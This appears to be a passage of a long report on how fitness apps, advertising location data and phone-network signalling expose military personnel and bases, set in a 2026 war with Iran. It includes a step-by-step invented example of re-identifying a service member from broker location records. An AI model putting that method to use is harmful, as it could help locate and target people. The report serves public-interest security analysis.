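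Bourdon and Schirer plotted the Strava activity of users at a French nuclear submarine base near Brest and found gaps of about two months, which suggested that the users had been at sea. One user confirmed this by complaining on Strava that it was hard to run again after two months in a "litter box". According to the5krunner, the submariners could record their runs because they had taken their smartwatches through the checkpoints where the base stops phones. The French navy called the situation problematic but not a major risk.

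### A run on the way to a war

On 13 March 2026 a young French naval officer ran about 7 km in circles on the deck of a warship and uploaded the run to a public profile. The route appeared in open water northwest of Cyprus, about 100 km off the Turkish coast. Le Monde obtained a satellite image of the area from the same day, which showed the Charles de Gaulle, France's only aircraft carrier. AP (2026) reported that the newspaper could not tell whether the officer had been on the carrier or one of its escorts. The same profile showed a run in Copenhagen in late February, when the carrier was across the water in Malmö.

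France had announced on 3 March that the carrier was going to the eastern Mediterranean, and its commander briefed reporters by video on the day of the run, so the general area was public. The UK Defence Journal argues that the precision and timing of the upload were the sensitive part. A satellite operator searching the whole eastern Mediterranean may miss a ship, but one who knows where it was an hour and a half ago has a much smaller area to cover, since a carrier at 20 knots can travel about 55 km in that time. A record of laps on a moving deck also drifts with the ship, so it could give an analyst a rough course and speed.

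The ship's position was of little use to an attacker by the time Le Monde published its story, six days after the run, but anyone watching the officer's profile on 13 March could have had it soon after the run ended. There is no sign that Iran or anyone else was watching, and nobody has reported an attack on the ship resulting from the run. A French military spokesman, Col. Guillaume Vernet, said the upload broke current guidelines, under which commanders restrict connected devices according to the level of threat.

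### British sites, April 2026

In April the British newspaper The i Paper reported that 519 people, including officers, intelligence staff, contractors and relatives, had publicly logged exercise at some of the country's most sensitive military sites since January. the5krunner's *Strava Exposes 519 UK Military Personnel at Nuclear Bases* (2026) summarises the findings by site. At Faslane, the Scottish base of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines, 110 people had recorded runs, and the newspaper linked one of them to a particular submarine. It also identified engineers at RAF Fylingdales, which monitors for ballistic missiles. At another secure site, someone had named a segment "Security Breach". The newspaper traced some people's home addresses through linked profiles.

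The Ministry of Defence replied that the use of fitness apps was not an operational threat and that the locations of the bases were already public, according to Sky News' *'It beggars belief'* (2026). A senior source at Northwood, the military's headquarters near London, called the data "damn good intelligence for the enemy". The ministry's reply does not address what the data reveals about individual staff. A map of Faslane does not show which of the people who work there serve on a given submarine, or where their families live. A foreign intelligence service could use those details for blackmail or recruitment, even if it never planned to attack the base.

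The newspaper also found people at RAF Akrotiri in Cyprus and on the island of Diego Garcia. Iran had targeted both bases that spring, which made it more urgent to know what an attacker could learn from Strava.

### Sky News and the bases that Iran struck

Sky News examined American bases in August 2026 and found more than 1,300 Strava users who had logged workouts at military sites in CENTCOM's area. Most used their real names. According to 凤凰网's *跑步APP泄露基地机密* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV, the records showed daily routines and when people left a base, and some revealed moves between bases, including a few bases that do not appear on public maps.

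The findings from Muwaffaq Salti, an air base in Jordan, drew the most attention. Troops there often posted their runs before the war. They stopped in March, after the fighting began, and resumed in April, with their runs concentrated around the barracks. About 76% of the recorded runs at the base began or ended at one housing area on its eastern side, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标*, 2026). On 17 July an Iranian missile attack hit the base's housing and killed three American soldiers. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported four deaths.

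The 76% figure covers only one base and describes where people started and finished their runs, but Red Star's headline presents it as the share of running tracks that coincided with Iranian bombing points. Soldiers usually set out from where they sleep, so one would expect a high share of runs near the barracks at any base.

Sky News also tracked a Navy contractor in Manama, the capital of Bahrain, where the US Fifth Fleet has its headquarters. The contractor regularly ran around the naval base and left after Iran attacked the base in the first hours of the war. After two days with no recorded runs, the contractor began running laps in the grounds of a Crowne Plaza hotel. Six days later Iran hit the hotel and injured two Pentagon employees.

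### Whether Iran used the data

There is no public evidence that Iran used Strava to choose a target. A special operations expert told Sky News that Iran was "almost certainly" using the app to follow American troops. Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, a British defence institute, said enemies should be expected to use such data to help build a picture of their targets. These are informed judgments about what Iran would do, and neither man is reported to have seen an Iranian document or intercepted message. An unnamed American official denied that tracking data had played an important part in the strikes, but offered no evidence and had a reason to play down a failure of discipline.

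Later reports have sounded more certain without adding proof. In November 2026 *Пробежки выдали военные тайны*, an article in the Russian tabloid Life.ru, relayed a report in the German newspaper Bild that Iran had used fitness apps, social media and advertising services to prepare its strikes. The article's headline says only that Iran "could have" used the apps.

Iran had many other ways to find the bases and the people in them. Vandermeersch's *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (2026), written for Bellingcat, examines four bases on Google Maps. At Camp Buehring in Kuwait, labels marked the headquarters and a gym, and Google's page for the gym showed when it was busiest. Iranian strikes destroyed both buildings. Photographs published by the US military helped confirm the location of the headquarters. Iran also reportedly received satellite images from Russia.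 The Financial Times's *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) describes attempts to locate American phones through the region's mobile networks before the war and in its early days.

People living near the bases sent in information too. On 30 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards complained that a platform had closed one of their accounts. They said people in Jordan, Kuwait and elsewhere had used the account to report American movements and precise details of bases, and they promised to open another.

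The choice of targets is not evidence that Iran used Strava either. A Washington Post review of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that Iran struck radars, satellite communications sites and aircraft, and no fitness app shows where those are. An American official suggested that Bahrain and Kuwait may have suffered so badly because they let the United States launch attacks from their territory. Iran does appear to have aimed at troop housing deliberately, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), but barracks are easy to recognise from above.

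The overlap between runs and strikes is also weak evidence because Iran damaged at least 20 American military sites, and American troops go running at nearly every large base. A map of Strava users and a map of strikes would share many places even if Iran had never used Strava. A better test would be whether Iran hit housing where troops uploaded runs more often than similar housing where they did not. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

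Strava could fill gaps left by satellite images. A picture of a barracks doesn't show whether anyone is sleeping there, and commanders in this war had moved people out of several bases. The runs that resumed at Muwaffaq Salti in April suggested that the housing was in use again, and they showed at what hours people were outside. But Iran had already struck the base in the earlier round of fighting and had until mid-July to learn from other sources that troops had returned.

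The attack on the hotel in Manama more strongly suggests the use of Strava. Hotels are not on any list of American bases, but the contractor's profile linked this one to the naval base within days. If other Pentagon employees were staying there, hotel workers, neighbours and anyone tracking phones could also have noticed them. The timing fits an attack that used Strava, but also one that relied on these other sources.

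Iran paid attention to what troops put online. Adm. Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, warned troops in July that Iran was using their photographs and videos to judge the success of its strikes, and CENTCOM had already confirmed that adversaries were exploiting commercial location data. Iranian analysts probably also looked at Strava, a free source that newspapers had been writing about for eight years. The public record does not show whether Strava data changed where any missile landed.

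In 2023 a gunman killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former submarine commander, while he was running in Krasnodar, Russia. Ukrainians blamed Rzhitsky for a missile attack that killed 23 civilians. He regularly posted runs and rides on Strava, and died near the end of a route he often used, according to Task & Purpose's *French sailor goes running, reveals flagship’s location via fitness app* (2026). A few hours after the shooting, the account of Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, "liked" Rzhitsky's latest upload. Budanov denied that his agency was involved. A killer could have learned the route from Rzhitsky's profile instead of following him.

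### Settings, defaults and rules

In response to these stories, Strava told Le Monde in 2024 that it expected "people working in sensitive professions to leverage the controls available to them", and it gave Sky News the same words in 2026.

Bourdon, who used Strava to look for people, agrees with the company about its privacy settings. He told GIJN that they were "actually quite good" and easy to reach, but that most of the people he was looking for did not use them. Ben Obese-Jecty, a British member of Parliament and former army officer, said that he had locked down his own profile years earlier and could not understand why the armed forces had not dealt with the problem.

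But Strava makes activities public unless the user changes the setting, and Dhondt and colleagues note that most people keep the default. A sailor who never opens the settings therefore publishes activities without deciding to. The settings have also been hard to follow. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* counts seven, some of which users could change only in a web browser.

Fitness services can make activities private by default, as Garmin Connect already did when Hassan and colleagues compared eight services in 2018. Strava has a commercial reason to prefer public activities, because people use the app to compare themselves with others and hidden runs do not count on its leaderboards. Competitive soldiers therefore also have a reason to keep their runs public.

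The5krunner argues that making new accounts private by default is the one technical change that would substantially reduce these incidents. It would help people who never think about the settings, but it wouldn't protect the millions of existing accounts unless Strava changed those too. It also wouldn't stop people who want an audience. For example, whoever named a running route "Security Breach" presumably knew that other people could see it.

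Privacy settings also cannot protect users from a flaw in the company's own systems. In September 2026 the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that the servers of Polarsteps, an app for recording journeys, were releasing more information than the app showed ordinary users. Follow the Money's reporters could trace more than 30 service members, according to The Brussels Times' *Sensitive data on Belgian military personnel exposed for months* (2026).

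Military rules have not made up for Strava's default settings. CENTCOM raised its restrictions on location features to the highest level on 28 February 2026, the day the war began, but troops at Muwaffaq Salti were posting runs again by April. France and Britain already had guidelines when the French officer ran laps at sea and 110 people logged runs at Faslane. Guards who collect phones at a gate may let through a smartwatch, which can record a run and upload it hours later.

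These breaches would be easier for commanders to detect than most, because the evidence is public. A security officer could log a fake Strava run inside the base, as Bourdon and Schirer did, and see which of the base's people appear.

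## Advertising data from phones in the Iran war

Commanders cannot easily check the location data that ordinary apps supply to the advertising trade, because brokers sell it privately and users don't choose to post it. A soldier who stays off Strava may still have a weather app, a puzzle game and a fuel-price app, each of which may send the phone's location to companies the soldier has never heard of. In April 2026 CENTCOM told Congress that it had received reports of adversaries using such data against American personnel in the Middle East.

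### From a weather app to a name

Suppose a mechanic at an American air base opens a weather app at home one night. The app has permission to read the phone's location to fetch the local forecast. To fill an advertising space in the app, an advertising exchange sends the phone's coordinates, the time and the advertising ID to dozens of possible bidders. One of them keeps the details and sells them to a data broker. The next morning, a fuel-price app on the same phone looks for nearby filling stations. A software development kit (SDK) inside that app sends the location and the same advertising ID to the SDK's maker, which supplies the same broker.

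The broker now has records from two apps whose developers may know nothing of each other. Sorting the file by advertising ID puts them side by side. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Pat Harrigan called the ID the "primary bridge" between auction data and SDK data in a letter of 4 September 2026 to the Pentagon's inspector general, which the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) published. For the invented mechanic, the sorted file might contain these lines:

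| Day and time | App and route | Where the coordinates fall |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 22:41 | Weather app, auction | 14 Alder Street |
| Tuesday 06:35 | Fuel-price app, SDK | Filling station on the road to the base |
| Tuesday 12:10 | Puzzle game, auction | Canteen beside the maintenance hangars |
| Tuesday 23:02 | Weather app, auction | 14 Alder Street |

A buyer who wants to find the base's staff might start with a month of records for 400,000 devices in the county. Keeping only the devices that appear inside the fence on at least ten weekdays removes passing drivers and most delivery crews, and might leave 5,000. The buyer then checks where each remaining device is between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Coordinates with four decimal places mark a spot to within about 11 metres, enough to tell most detached houses apart if the phone's reading is that accurate.

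Only one of the 5,000 devices stays at 14 Alder Street overnight. Property records show that two people own the house, and a broker's list of service members includes one of them. The buyer can now link that person's name to the advertising ID and to every later record that carries it. If the device leaves Alder Street in January and then appears at a base in Jordan, the buyer has learned of a deployment.

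Real files are harder to interpret. Some apps report a location only when the user opens them, and some coordinates are guesses based on the phone's internet address, which can be off by kilometres. The phone might also belong to a lodger. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Fox, Master and colleagues, 2023), a report by the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, noted that neither the Army nor the Pentagon had confirmed the accuracy of the data that brokers sell.

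A birth date, a gender and a ZIP code may be enough to identify one person, according to Biometric Update's *DoD service members, others face security risks from publicly accessible digital data*. Even so, brokers often describe files without names as anonymous.

### Tests on American troops

In 2016, a government contractor used this method to show senior officers at the US Joint Special Operations Command that phones had travelled from bases used by special operations units to an abandoned cement factory in Syria. American special forces and their allies were reportedly using the factory as a staging area. The Wall Street Journal first reported the presentation in 2021, and the contractor discussed it with Wired in 2024, according to a letter to the Pentagon of 28 May 2026, also published by the Office of Senator Wyden (2026).

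The contractor was working for the American side, so the briefing does not show that an enemy had found the factory. But the locations of the American bases were no secret, and a foreign intelligence service could have followed the same phones from them to the factory without knowing about it in advance.

In 2024 journalists from Wired and two German news outlets did something similar with a free sample from a US-based broker, which contained 3 billion location points from 11 million devices. The sample covered at least 11 military sites in Germany. The journalists identified 12,313 devices that had apparently been in or around these sites, and tracked some of them off base. Master and colleagues noted that some of the journeys ran from people's homes to intelligence facilities and nuclear sites.

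The figure of 12,313 includes any cleaners, German employees and neighbours whose phones were close enough, as well as soldiers. Checking the phones' locations on nights and weekdays would remove many of these other people. The sample consisted of past records, so an analyst could use it to learn when a shift changes or where an officer sleeps, but not where a convoy is now.

The journalists' file identified devices but did not name people. Justin Sherman's team at Duke University had already bought data that could help supply the names. Fox and colleagues, whose institute funded the Duke study, reported that it sampled 12 of an estimated 5,000 brokers worldwide and bought from three. The purchases show that a buyer can get identified records of service members, but the sample is too small to show how many brokers would sell them.

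Fox and colleagues also searched a published catalogue of 650,000 audience segments, which are ready-made groups of people whom advertisers can pay to reach. The catalogue came from an advertising platform owned by Microsoft and covered 93 sellers. Some segments covered people with large debts or an urgent need for a loan. Others covered customers of USAA, a bank that serves military families, and distinguished those who visited its branches in person. A foreign recruiter might look for people who appear in both the debt and USAA groups. The researchers did not buy the lists, so they could not say whether the people in a segment fitted its description.

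Some of the data came from shops and services meant for troops. The researchers found 22 advertising trackers and 14 third-party cookies on the shopping website of the exchange service, which runs stores on Army and Air Force bases. Its managers blamed a switch between two analytics providers and said a new site would fix most of the problems.

### What CENTCOM told Congress

In October 2025, less than five months before the war with Iran began, a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) held a hearing on how adversaries use public and commercial data against the Pentagon. After the fighting started, Congress asked CENTCOM whether it had received reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target American personnel in its region.

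CENTCOM answered on 14 April 2026 that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries exploiting phone advertising data "to target or surveil" military staff. An intelligence group called the Threat Fusion Cell had tracked the threats and reported them to the staff who protect troops and bases. CENTCOM had also sent these protection staff its assessments of how adversaries could use the data for targeting.

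The answer confirms that there was more than one report about people in the war zone and that CENTCOM took the reports seriously enough to circulate them. CENTCOM did not name Iran or any other adversary. It also did not say how the adversary got the data, whether the data came from personal or government phones, or whether CENTCOM's analysts had verified the reports. The words "target or surveil" could also describe someone watching a base without ever attacking it. CENTCOM mentioned no strike, casualty or date.

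CENTCOM confirmed only that it had reports of adversaries using location data to target troops, but the lawmakers made stronger claims. In May they wrote that the Pentagon had confirmed that adversaries "are exploiting" the data for this purpose, and in September Wyden and Harrigan wrote that adversaries had done so. The lawmakers tried and failed to get more information, and the Pentagon did not reply to questions from Reuters, whose story Dawn published as *Pentagon says US military personnel reportedly being targeted using location data* (2026).

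The letters may be based on secret evidence. In *US military disables ad trackers amid concerns over troops’ safety* (Slayton, 2026), Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that Wyden sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee and publishes letters like these to draw attention to urgent classified matters.

The most specific public claim comes from the Financial Times. An anonymous American official told the newspaper they believed people linked to Iran had used commercial advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. A source also said that Iran was suspected of using advertising software there to find hotels where US government staff and contractors were staying. Iran and allied militias did hit several hotels in Iraq and the Gulf.

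Together with CENTCOM's answer, this is better evidence that a hostile service obtained the data than any published about Strava. It does not show that the data led to a particular strike. Experts told the newspaper that linking an attack to digital surveillance would take more investigation, because Iran also had human spotters and could read hotel reviews and Facebook posts some personnel had written. An American official denied that tracking had played a significant role.

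The hotel in Manama where a Navy contractor logged runs on Strava illustrates the difficulty. A government spending database listed several contracts for the hotel to provide lodging, laundry and other services to the US defence department, so an Iranian analyst could have found the hotel in the database without tracking a phone.

### Roaming networks

Iran may also have located American phones without app data. When an American phone roams in Bahrain, its home network needs a record of which local network is serving it in order to route calls. Older phone networks exchange this information through a signalling system called SS7, which engineers designed when the few existing operators trusted one another. Anyone with access to the system can send a request, known as an SS7 ping, about a subscriber and may get back the phone's rough location.

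The research project Mobile Surveillance Monitor gave the Financial Times data on a wave of these pings that hit Middle Eastern networks before the war and in its first days. Two security experts who examined the data said it suggested a coordinated campaign. Gary Miller of Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance, linked at least some of the attempts to an Iranian phone operator. Iranian operators have roaming agreements across the region, so they are technically able to send such pings abroad.

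This evidence identifies a likely source more clearly than anything published about the advertising data, but it records attempts that the networks blocked and does not show how many others succeeded. A Bahraini government spokesperson said the country's operators had to use firewalls and other protections.

An SS7 ping targets a particular subscriber, so the sender must already know whom to look for. Someone with an advertising file can start with a place and find which phones go there. A foreign service could use an advertising file to pick out someone at a base, a broker's contact list to find that person's number, and SS7 to look for the phone during an attack. There is no public evidence that Iran combined these methods in this way.

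Turning off the advertising ID, or even the phone's GPS, does not prevent tracking through SS7, because the network needs a phone's rough location to serve it. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, warned that attackers can also use SS7 to intercept text messages and listen to calls. Newer networks do not fully solve the problem, since phones often switch back to older systems for calls and texts.

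The DoD Office of Inspector General opened an audit of the Pentagon's main wireless contract in April 2025, after a request from Wyden and Senator Eric Schmitt. The contract covered more than 568,000 lines for phones, tablets and other devices in January 2026. Auditors found that officials had not examined the carriers' security measures, according to Slayton (2026), in *Pentagon’s wireless services left locations, data exposed, watchdog finds*. Records of who sent a message, when and from where could help an attacker locate a command post or a safe house.

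Officials also knew that outsiders could read ordinary text messages to and from military phones, but had issued no policy to protect those messages. The auditors found no evidence that foreign intelligence services had compromised the military's accounts, according to Raw Story's *Hegseth leaves troops exposed to spies as Pentagon ignores phone security warnings* (2026). None of the auditors' three recommendations had been resolved when the audit appeared in October.

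### Videos of strikes

CENTCOM warned that Iran was using troops' own videos to judge its strikes, Slayton reported, and the warning also mentioned photographs and troops' "reactions". A video posted a few minutes after an explosion can show which building is burning and whether a missile fell short. That is useful for aiming the next missile, while location data is more useful for choosing the target.

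The warning does not specify which videos Iran used or whether it corrected its aim as a result. The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that some personnel in the Middle East could be ordered to give up their phones because of the videos. Collecting the phones and switching them off would also stop them from sending advertising data and being located through SS7. But it would cut troops off from their families, and commanders would have to repeat the search whenever new people arrived.

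### Location rules and advertising IDs

CENTCOM already had rules on location features when the war began. Its policy letter of 4 December 2025 ties them to the Force Protection Condition, the military's alert scale for attacks on its people and bases. On 28 February 2026 CENTCOM's commander ordered the highest level, Delta, across the region, which brought in the strictest controls.

Personal smartphones were still legal, so CENTCOM had to rely on their owners to switch off location features. More than 1,300 Strava users logged workouts at military sites in the region, so many troops had left location on at some point.

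Government phones were not fully protected either. Congress asked whether all those in the region had their advertising IDs disabled, as the government's own cybersecurity agency recommends. CENTCOM answered "Yes", but explained that administrators had turned off personalised advertising and not a setting called Ad Targeting Information, which users could still change. The Pentagon's technology agency was testing a way to disable that setting. The lawmakers concluded in the May letter that the advertising ID was still active. CENTCOM also could not yet turn off location services completely on government phones, and expected to be able to do so by 6 May, more than nine weeks after the war began.

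The memos published by the Office of Senator Wyden in September, together with a statement from the Army to Reuters, show when each part of the military disabled the IDs on the devices it issues:

| Organisation | Phones and tablets | Windows computers |
|---|---|---|
| Army | By default since at least February 2026 | Since before 2021 |
| Air Force | Android: 23 to 27 July 2026; Apple: no date given | 23 to 27 July 2026 |
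| Navy and Marine Corps | No date given | Not listed separately |
| Special Operations Command | No date given | "Recently", as of 28 July 2026 |

The Army's date seems to conflict with CENTCOM's answer in April that users could still change an advertising setting. Both statements could be true if CENTCOM was describing phones that another part of the Pentagon managed. The Air Force's delay is harder to excuse, because it dealt with its Android and Windows devices only after lawmakers had asked about the IDs, ten years after the contractor had demonstrated the danger.

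Once an administrator disables the ID, an app that asks for it receives a row of zeros. In the invented example, the broker would still have the four records but no shared number to link them. Zach Edwards, co-founder of a company that works on advertising privacy, told Reuters that disabling the ID should keep the devices' locations out of bulk data sold by many vendors.

Edwards also warned that companies could still track people by combining technical details of a phone with network or location data. A phone of a particular model that connects from the same home internet address every night is easy to recognise without an advertising ID. Girish and colleagues found that some SDKs also collect identifiers that users cannot reset.

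### Why the data is still on sale

In September Wyden and Harrigan wrote that location data from military sites was reportedly still available to buy, and suggested three explanations. One, which fits the Air Force's dates, was that some parts of the Pentagon had not fully disabled the IDs or had done so only recently. Anyone who bought records from the Air Force's Android phones in June still has them, and brokers can keep selling their copies. Galperin told Slayton that data from earlier months could still be useful to adversaries but would not show where people are now.

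Brokers may also have found ways to link records without the advertising ID, using the technical details Edwards described. If so, disabling the ID would make their work harder but would not stop it.

The lawmakers were most alarmed by the possibility that all the data now comes from personal phones. Much of it probably does. The Pentagon's main wireless contract covers about 568,000 lines, while the Army alone has more than 1.1 million soldiers and civilians, so most of the phones on a base are probably private. Michael Stokes, a former CIA official who now works for a secure communications company, told the Financial Times that government employees often choose their own smartphones over secure ones, or carry both. If someone carries both, the personal phone reveals the location of the official one, however carefully an administrator has configured the official phone.

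An investigator could use location records to find out how much each explanation matters. Records from August 2026 or later that contain a working advertising ID would point to personal phones, or to government phones that administrators had missed. Records with no advertising ID that a broker had still joined into one person's history would show that other identifiers were enough to link them. Wyden and Harrigan asked the inspector general to run this kind of search on location files that the Pentagon and other agencies had already bought.

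The lawmakers asked for a reply by 2 October, but the inspector general does not appear to have published one. The Pentagon told Reuters in September that it would answer them directly. The audit published in October responded to the senators' 2024 request and covered phone companies, not data brokers.

### Training and trackers

In 2023, Fox and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute warned that the Army "should not over-rely" on annual training that encourages people to protect themselves. Training can persuade a soldier to deny a weather app access to the phone's location, but it cannot show the soldier which broker already holds last year's records. Drivers also have no practical way to opt out of the data collection in a new car.

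The researchers suggested that the Army run a service that asks brokers to delete data about troops and their families, and set up a team to search commercial data for traces of Army units, as an enemy would. They did not test whether these measures work. A deletion service would have to deal with thousands of brokers, some of them abroad, and only some American states gave residents a legal right to have their data deleted. North Carolina and Washington, which both have large bases, were not among them at the time. In the May letter, the lawmakers asked the Pentagon to start smaller, by enrolling staff who are residents of California in that state's system for sending one deletion request to many brokers.

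The Army has more control over its own networks. Of the 212 trackers that Master and colleagues found among the most requested addresses, 57 served advertising, and 77 came from two services owned by Adobe, which also sells software to the military. The researchers could not tell whether the Pentagon had knowingly allowed this tracking or had left default settings in place.

The Army already had a system that opens websites on a remote server and can strip out tracking code before the page reaches the user, but administrators had let the trackers bypass it. Master and colleagues' main recommendation was to end those exemptions, which would cost little. They also recommended writing limits on data collection into software contracts. They acknowledged that equipment elsewhere in the network might already have blocked some of the trackers.

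None of this would protect the mechanic with the weather app. The remote browsing system does not cover smartphones, even government-issued ones, because they connect through commercial phone companies.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon also buys the kind of data that exposes its staff. US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from several consumer apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. The Defense Intelligence Agency has obtained location data from smartphones, including some in the United States.

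The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location history, and in June 2026 it extended the rule to shorter periods. Government agencies argue that the rule covers only data they compel a company to provide, and that they may buy similar records from a broker without a warrant. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop such purchases in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

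These purchases give the Pentagon a reason to want the market to survive. The lawmakers accused it of encouraging the industry's growth. The Pentagon has not revealed how much data it buys, so outsiders cannot judge how much the brokers depend on its money. The purchases could also help protect troops, because analysts could search the data for military phones and find out which brokers were selling it. In May the lawmakers asked whether anyone at the Pentagon was doing this.

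Harrigan is proposing a law to stop technology companies from selling data about government employees. To obey it, a broker would have to know which phones belong to them, and a list of those phones would be valuable to a spy. Fox and colleagues suggested limiting the collection of location data for advertising within a set distance of military bases. This would not require a list of people, but it would work only for bases whose locations the government is willing to disclose. If officials had asked brokers to delete every record near an abandoned cement factory in Syria, they would have revealed that the site was sensitive.

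## Apps marketed to American troops: a study of 242 of them

The maker of a calculator for the Army fitness test has a good idea which of its users are soldiers, whereas the maker of a weather app does not, so anyone who buys the weather app's location data has to work that out from the places the phones visit. For *No Privacy for Privates* (2026), Shinkle, Mukherjee and colleagues from Purdue University, Florida International University, the Army Cyber Institute and West Point studied 242 apps aimed at the American military and surveyed 103 people with military ties. West Point sponsored the work through the Army Cyber Institute.

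### How the researchers found the apps

Google's app store has no military category, so the researchers drew up 55 search terms with Army colleagues and collected up to 100 results for each. This produced 719 different apps. Two researchers read every description and kept the 168 apps that addressed American service members or veterans, or dealt with the US military. Further searches added 32.

Store searches favour popular apps, so the researchers also went through 1,500 threads on seven Reddit forums about the armed services and found another 42 apps.

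The collection includes banking apps from USAA and Navy Federal, the Department of Veterans Affairs' health app, uniform guides, promotion study guides and military dating apps. It also includes military ringtones and a magazine about air forces, and people who use these may never have served.

### What the tests could detect

The researchers were able to download and analyse 223 of the apps. They began with static analysis, examining each app's files without running the app, to list the permissions it can request and the SDKs it contains. This shows what an app could do, but some apps declare permissions they never use.

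In the dynamic analysis, a program ran each app for five minutes, pressed its buttons and looked for boxes that asked for a name, an email address or other personal details.

Only the network analysis showed what left the phone. The researchers routed the app's traffic through their own software, which decrypted it. They typed an invented name, email address and phone number into the app, then searched the outgoing data for those details. Some apps send a hash instead, which is a code computed from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, so the researchers could compute the hashes of these details in advance and search for those too.

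| Permission in the app | Share of apps | Information the app sent | Share of apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 38% | Email address | 17% |
| Approximate location | 34% | Name | 15% |
| Phone status | 28% | Phone number | 10% |
| Precise location | 27% | Military base or branch | 5% |
| Microphone | 21% | Address | 5% |
| Contacts | 14% | Date of birth | 3% |
| Location while the app is closed | 4% | Gender; age | 2% each |

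Of the apps analysed, 64% contained at least one SDK from another company. The most common were Google's tools for measuring how people use an app (59%) and for reporting crashes (50%). Far fewer apps sent out personal details during testing, with 19% sending them to the developer's own servers and 3% to known outside services.

The 3% probably understates what outside companies receive. The researchers searched for personal details and signs of location, but they do not mention searching for advertising IDs. They also could not always break an app's encryption, and could not analyse 30 apps that required a login. Some of those 30 must be among the 223, presumably because the researchers could inspect the files but not use the app.

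### Incomplete privacy labels

Google and Apple require developers to list the data an app collects, in what Google calls a Data Safety section and Apple calls a privacy label. Developers fill these in themselves, and nobody routinely checks them. Shinkle and colleagues found that 40% of the apps collected or shared more data than they disclosed. On Google's store, 12% failed to disclose that they collected names and 10% that they collected email addresses. Among the 80 apps that the researchers also tested on iPhones, the figures were 21% for names and 25% for email addresses.

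The 40% figure is hard to reconcile with the network results. At most 22% of the apps sent any of the listed personal details to anyone, so either many of the discrepancies must come from the other tests or the 40% must refer to a smaller group of apps. The paper also reports that 15% of apps shared email addresses without disclosing it, although it found only 3% sending personal details to outside services. It does not explain either difference. The labels are clearly unreliable, but the 40% figure does not show that the researchers caught that share of the apps leaking data.

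### Where the code comes from

The researchers also traced each app's code to a country, using the developer's address in Google's store and the headquarters of each SDK's maker. An address was listed for 205 apps, and 28 of those (13.7%) had foreign developers. Five were in Britain, three each in Canada, China, India and Turkey, and two in Indonesia. Argentina, Armenia, Australia, Colombia, Greece, Pakistan, Spain, Uzbekistan and Vietnam had one each. All three Chinese apps offer practice for the ASVAB, the military's enlistment test, so many of their users have probably not joined yet.

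Foreign SDKs appeared in 30 apps, some of which had several:

| Country | SDKs and number of apps |
|---|---|
| China | Huawei HMS Core (12), RjFun (2), Mintegral (1) |
| Israel | AppsFlyer (7), ironSource (2) |
| Germany | Adjust (3) |
| India | InMobi (2), CleverTap (1) |
| Russia | Yandex Ads (2), Pushwoosh (1) |
| United Kingdom | Countly (1), UXCam (1) |
| Canada | Tapstream (1) |
| Switzerland | AppBrain (1) |

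The paper reports that 15.3% of the apps have foreign SDKs, but it seems to count an app once for each foreign SDK it contains. According to its summary, over 13% of the apps contain foreign code, but that figure matches the share of apps with foreign developers, without counting those with foreign SDKs. Including those brings the total to more than 50 of the 242 apps, or over a fifth.

The Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats. The researchers found SDKs from China or Russia in 18 apps (7.4% of the 242) and none from Iran or North Korea. Five of the 12 apps with Huawei's SDK are for the National Guard in Alabama, Alaska, Michigan, Mississippi and New York. Their technical names begin the same way, so one developer may have built all five.

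HMS Core's functions include maps, advertising and notifications. The US communications regulator declared Huawei a national security threat in 2020, partly because of China's security laws. The researchers saw no data going to Huawei's servers or to servers in Russia, but they warn that an SDK's maker could start collecting data later through an update.

These counts apply only to Android. The iPhone versions sent the same data, but the researchers did not check which SDKs they contained. A headquarters address does not show where a company's programmers work or where it stores data. Developers can also give the store a false address, so the true number of foreign apps may be higher.

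### The developer who did not know

Reddit users in the study most often mentioned Hots&Cots, an app in which soldiers review their barracks and dining halls. The app contained an SDK from the Chinese company Huawei, although its developer, a former Army sergeant, had not knowingly added any Chinese code. Huawei's SDK came with an SDK from OneSignal, a company that delivers notifications.

OneSignal had a commercial reason to include Huawei's code. New Huawei phones can't use Google's notification channel, according to OneSignal's *Announcing Huawei HMS Support*, so an app needs Huawei's to reach them. OneSignal's *Huawei SDK setup* explains that if an app contains both channels, OneSignal uses Google's by default. Huawei's code was therefore probably not delivering any notifications on most American soldiers' phones.

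When Shinkle and colleagues told the developer about the Huawei code, the developer contacted OneSignal and got no reply. The developer then switched to another notification company and told users why. The researchers had written to the makers of all 12 apps, and they report only this developer removing the code. They also notified the Russian companies behind the two apps with Yandex's advertising code but got no response.

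### Pushwoosh and the Army's own app

The US Army had already approved an app with Russian code. In 2016 someone at the National Training Center in California, where units train before going overseas, built an app with local news, phone numbers and a map. The Russian code was a free version of Pushwoosh's notification software. At least 1,000 people downloaded the app before it fell out of use in 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *Official US Army app had Russian code, may have harvested user data*.

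Pushwoosh presented itself as American, but the Reuters investigation *Russian software disguised as American finds its way into U.S. Army* (Pearson and Taylor, 2022) revealed that the company's headquarters were in Novosibirsk, Siberia. Its American filings had listed a California address that did not exist, and it had sought customers through LinkedIn profiles of two invented executives in Washington. Max Konev, the founder, said a marketing agency had created the profiles to sell the product, not to hide the company's origins. He also said Pushwoosh had no connection with the Russian government and kept its data in the United States and Germany.

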